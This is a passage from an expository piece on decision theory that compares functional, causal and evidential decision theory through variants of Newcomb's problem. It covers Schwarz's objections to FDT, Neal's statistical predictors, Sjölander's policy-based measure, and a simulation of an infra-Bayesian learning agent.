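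The parties also sometimes disagree about which agents are foolish. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which people may look inside the opaque box before they choose, and those who look and still take one box end up richest. He calls them insane and says everyone agrees that they should take the extra $1,000. But according to FDT, agents should leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent version of the problem. Both sides agree about who gets rich, and each finds this compatible with its own view of who is rational.

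### Good dispositions and irrational acts

Followers of FDT can ask why it matters if an act looks foolish when the disposition behind it makes them rich. Schwarz answers that a useful disposition can produce an irrational act. In his version of the twins' problem, a prisoner and her clone get one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. Pairs who stay silent do better, but he still thinks each prisoner should confess.

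A reader called Vic suggested that the advantage comes only from being thought irrational. Ideally, the predictor would mistake you for a one-boxer, and you would then take both boxes. Schwarz agreed, but said that in one sense it would also be better to have been irrational all along, since the predictor would then very likely have filled the box. If the predictor is reliable, you are unlikely to seem like a one-boxer without being one.

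Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a reason to stop calling the act irrational. As Schwarz describes their view, a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent. He rejects that standard here for the same reason as in the blackmail case.

He also describes a case in which the disposition itself seems bad. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if following FDT meant having no children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, and therefore under FDT he should have children. Followers of FDT have much worse lives in this situation than followers of CDT.

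artifax replied that the story falls apart if every generation faced the same choice, because each father would need the same reason as his son and the chain would never start. If the father only probably chose as his son does, then FDT at least makes the son more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he meant the second version, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in it. The disagreement seems to be about whom to count. Among people who exist, those who stay childless live better. If the count includes people who might never have been born, then having a father who followed FDT was an advantage, although the luckiest son of such a father is one who follows CDT himself.

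In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) proposed to settle the matter by having agents that follow FDT, CDT and EDT compete in an evolutionary simulation, and reported that FDT performs well. Such a contest compares how well dispositions perform, so it can't answer Schwarz's objection, which is about acts.

### Could anyone predict people this well?

These arguments would matter less if nobody could meet such a predictor. Ahmed, who defends one-boxing, calls Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. Neal thinks people could face it if the predictor needs only moderate accuracy, and he describes how to build such a predictor from ordinary statistics.

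Suppose that 1,000 people belong to two groups, which the predictor can tell apart:

| | Would take one box | Would take both |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (800 people) | 40 | 760 |
| Group 2 (200 people) | 110 | 90 |

If the predictor always predicts the choice that most of a person's group makes, it correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). Neal wants the same accuracy for both kinds of chooser. The predictor can achieve this by also predicting one-boxing for a random 13.9% of Group 1, which brings its accuracy to about 77% for both. The expected value under EDT is then $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing, so the theories give different recommendations, as they do with Omega.

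The predictor first has to find out how each group chooses. It has to use fake evidence to convince a sample of people that they are facing a real predictor with a certain accuracy, and then record what they do, because people in a survey may not do what they say they would. If the sample's choices don't allow that accuracy, the predictor tries again with a different figure until it finds one that they do allow. Neal says this would take "guile" and ample funds, but no new technology.

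A psychological experiment gives the idea some support. In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had used their earlier answers to predict their choice in a small Newcomb problem. There was no program, but 65% of them took one box. The experimenters later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because the experimenters chose the rule to fit the same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

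Participants must also see their own choice as evidence about the prediction, which they can't do if they know too much. In a story by the philosopher Christopher Viger and colleagues, a philosophy student learns that the predictor asked her only whether she studied philosophy. If she knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. The problem remains if participants don't know which group they are in, and roughly remains if they know their group but not how its members choose. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor is right 70% of the time overall, and someone who knows that she belongs to a group containing a fifth of the population should be about 63% confident that it predicted her correctly.

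Private knowledge is a greater threat to the design, because a participant who thinks of a clever new argument for taking both boxes may doubt that anyone could have predicted it from statistics about other people. Neal concedes that only a trial could show whether the design would work, but he only needs a case that people can imagine without assuming anything fantastic.

### The same prediction for everyone

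Neal argues that people should take both boxes when the prediction comes from statistics like these. He begins with a simpler, impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most of the population would take one box, and leaves everyone's empty if most would take both. Participants learn that 80% of the population would make the same choice, but not which one.

A participant who thinks the two possibilities equally likely, and who regards herself as typical, should treat her own choice as evidence. If she takes one box, the probability that the majority does too is

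0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000, while CDT recommends both boxes as usual. But whichever choice the majority makes, each two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than each one-boxer, so nobody can fault the two-boxers for ending up poorer.

If there were two towns of 1,000 people, one with each kind of majority, the payoffs would be:

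| | Town where 800 take one box | Town where 800 take both | Average over both towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $1,000,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Two-boxers | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $201,000 |

Two-boxers are richer than one-boxers within each town but poorer overall, because most of them live in the town with empty boxes. The town explains the overall gap, as eye colour does in Bluecomb. A follower of EDT can still argue that the overall average is the right guide for her, because she doesn't know which town she lives in.

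The predictor that uses groups works much like the one that uses towns, with each group corresponding to a town. In the example with 1,000 people, everyone in Group 2 finds a full box, and in Group 1 one-boxers and two-boxers have the same 13.9% chance of finding one. Two-boxers are therefore $1,000 richer on average within each group. This makes the causalist's explanation very convincing for statistical predictors. It is less convincing for a predictor that models the agent's own reasoning, since there may be no similar grouping within which the choice is independent of the prediction. Even an agent following FDT should take both boxes if old records of other people's choices don't count as a model of its own decision procedure.

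Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and the books they have read. A predictor is right about 80% of the townspeople, perhaps because it has seen the church membership lists or the bowling scores. A participant who reaches for both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty but doesn't know which of these differences is responsible. Neal thinks she would clearly take both boxes if she knew exactly how her choice and the prediction were causally connected. Since this holds for every possible connection, he concludes that she should also take both when she doesn't know which one is real.

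Ahmed had already answered a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock, in which a genetic test can reveal what the predictor knew. The agent's choice is a sign of what the box contains only before the test. Ahmed says these are two different problems, so different acts may be rational before and after the test. Assuming that only causal connections matter would beg the question against EDT.

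The answer is consistent, but it seems to have an odd consequence. In Newcomb Coin Toss, an agent that follows EDT pays $2,000 because it expects that learning about the light would change its choice for the worse. Neal gives an example in which the agent instead pays to learn something. Suppose a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to adopt a decision rule that recommends smoking. Without a test, an agent that follows EDT would not smoke. But it seems that the agent would also pay a small sum to be tested for the lesion, and would then smoke whatever the result. Neal considers this clearly irrational.

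### Imposing a theory on a population

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without saying what they are measuring. He proposes measuring a theory by the average payoff if a policy-maker could make everyone in a population follow it, perhaps through education. By this measure, CDT does at least as well as EDT if the agents' beliefs are accurate and their theory affects their payoffs only through their acts.

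Newcomb's problem can break the second condition, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if the policy-maker imposes CDT instead of EDT. With accurate beliefs and a predictor good enough for EDT to recommend one box, the average payoff under CDT minus the average payoff under EDT is

$1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000.

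CDT therefore wins if Δ is below 0.001, and EDT wins if Δ is above it. The result depends on whether the predictor's predictions would change if people changed how they decide, and its accuracy before the policy isn't enough to determine that.

In the case of the predictor with two groups, which theory does better depends on whether the predictor updates its records. If it keeps using its old records, it fills about 31% of the boxes whatever the policy-maker does, so everyone would average about $311,000 under EDT and $312,000 under CDT. If it gathers new records after the policy takes effect and predicts perfectly, the averages are $1,000,000 under EDT and $1,000 under CDT. A theory that randomises could beat both if a small chance of two-boxing barely affects the prediction, as in Neal's case with three simulations and a majority vote.

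A causalist can accept all of this. A policy-maker who acts before the prediction can cause the predictor to fill the boxes, so teaching people EDT may be the right policy by CDT's own standard. The measure ranks theories by the results of having people follow them, so it doesn't settle what someone should do once the boxes are full.

### A learning agent in Newcomb's problem

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) simulated Newcomb's problem in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a framework for agents that have no good basis for assigning probabilities to some possibilities. The agent considers a set of possible environments and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result.

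In the simulation, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The agent picks a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The agent's average payoff is 10 times this probability, plus 1 − p for the dollar it takes when it two-boxes. Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore changes the payoff by 20α − 11, which is positive when α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 90%, always taking one box earns $9 on average, and always taking both earns $2. Over 1,000 episodes at each level of accuracy, the agent consistently chose the best policy.

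Aryal and colleagues say it outperforms classical decision theories, but they also note that an EDT agent would take one box here. They object that the agent would do so for the wrong reason. The simulation can't test that objection, because both agents would earn the same.

The agent also had nothing to learn, because the programmers gave it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Since the rules are fully known, its caution about worst cases makes no difference either. It succeeds because it evaluates whole policies and its model includes the prediction's dependence on the policy. At each step, the program passes the chosen policy to the environment, which then produces the prediction. A follower of CDT who could choose a policy before the predictor read it would also take one box. The theories disagree only when the prediction is already fixed and the agent can still reconsider.
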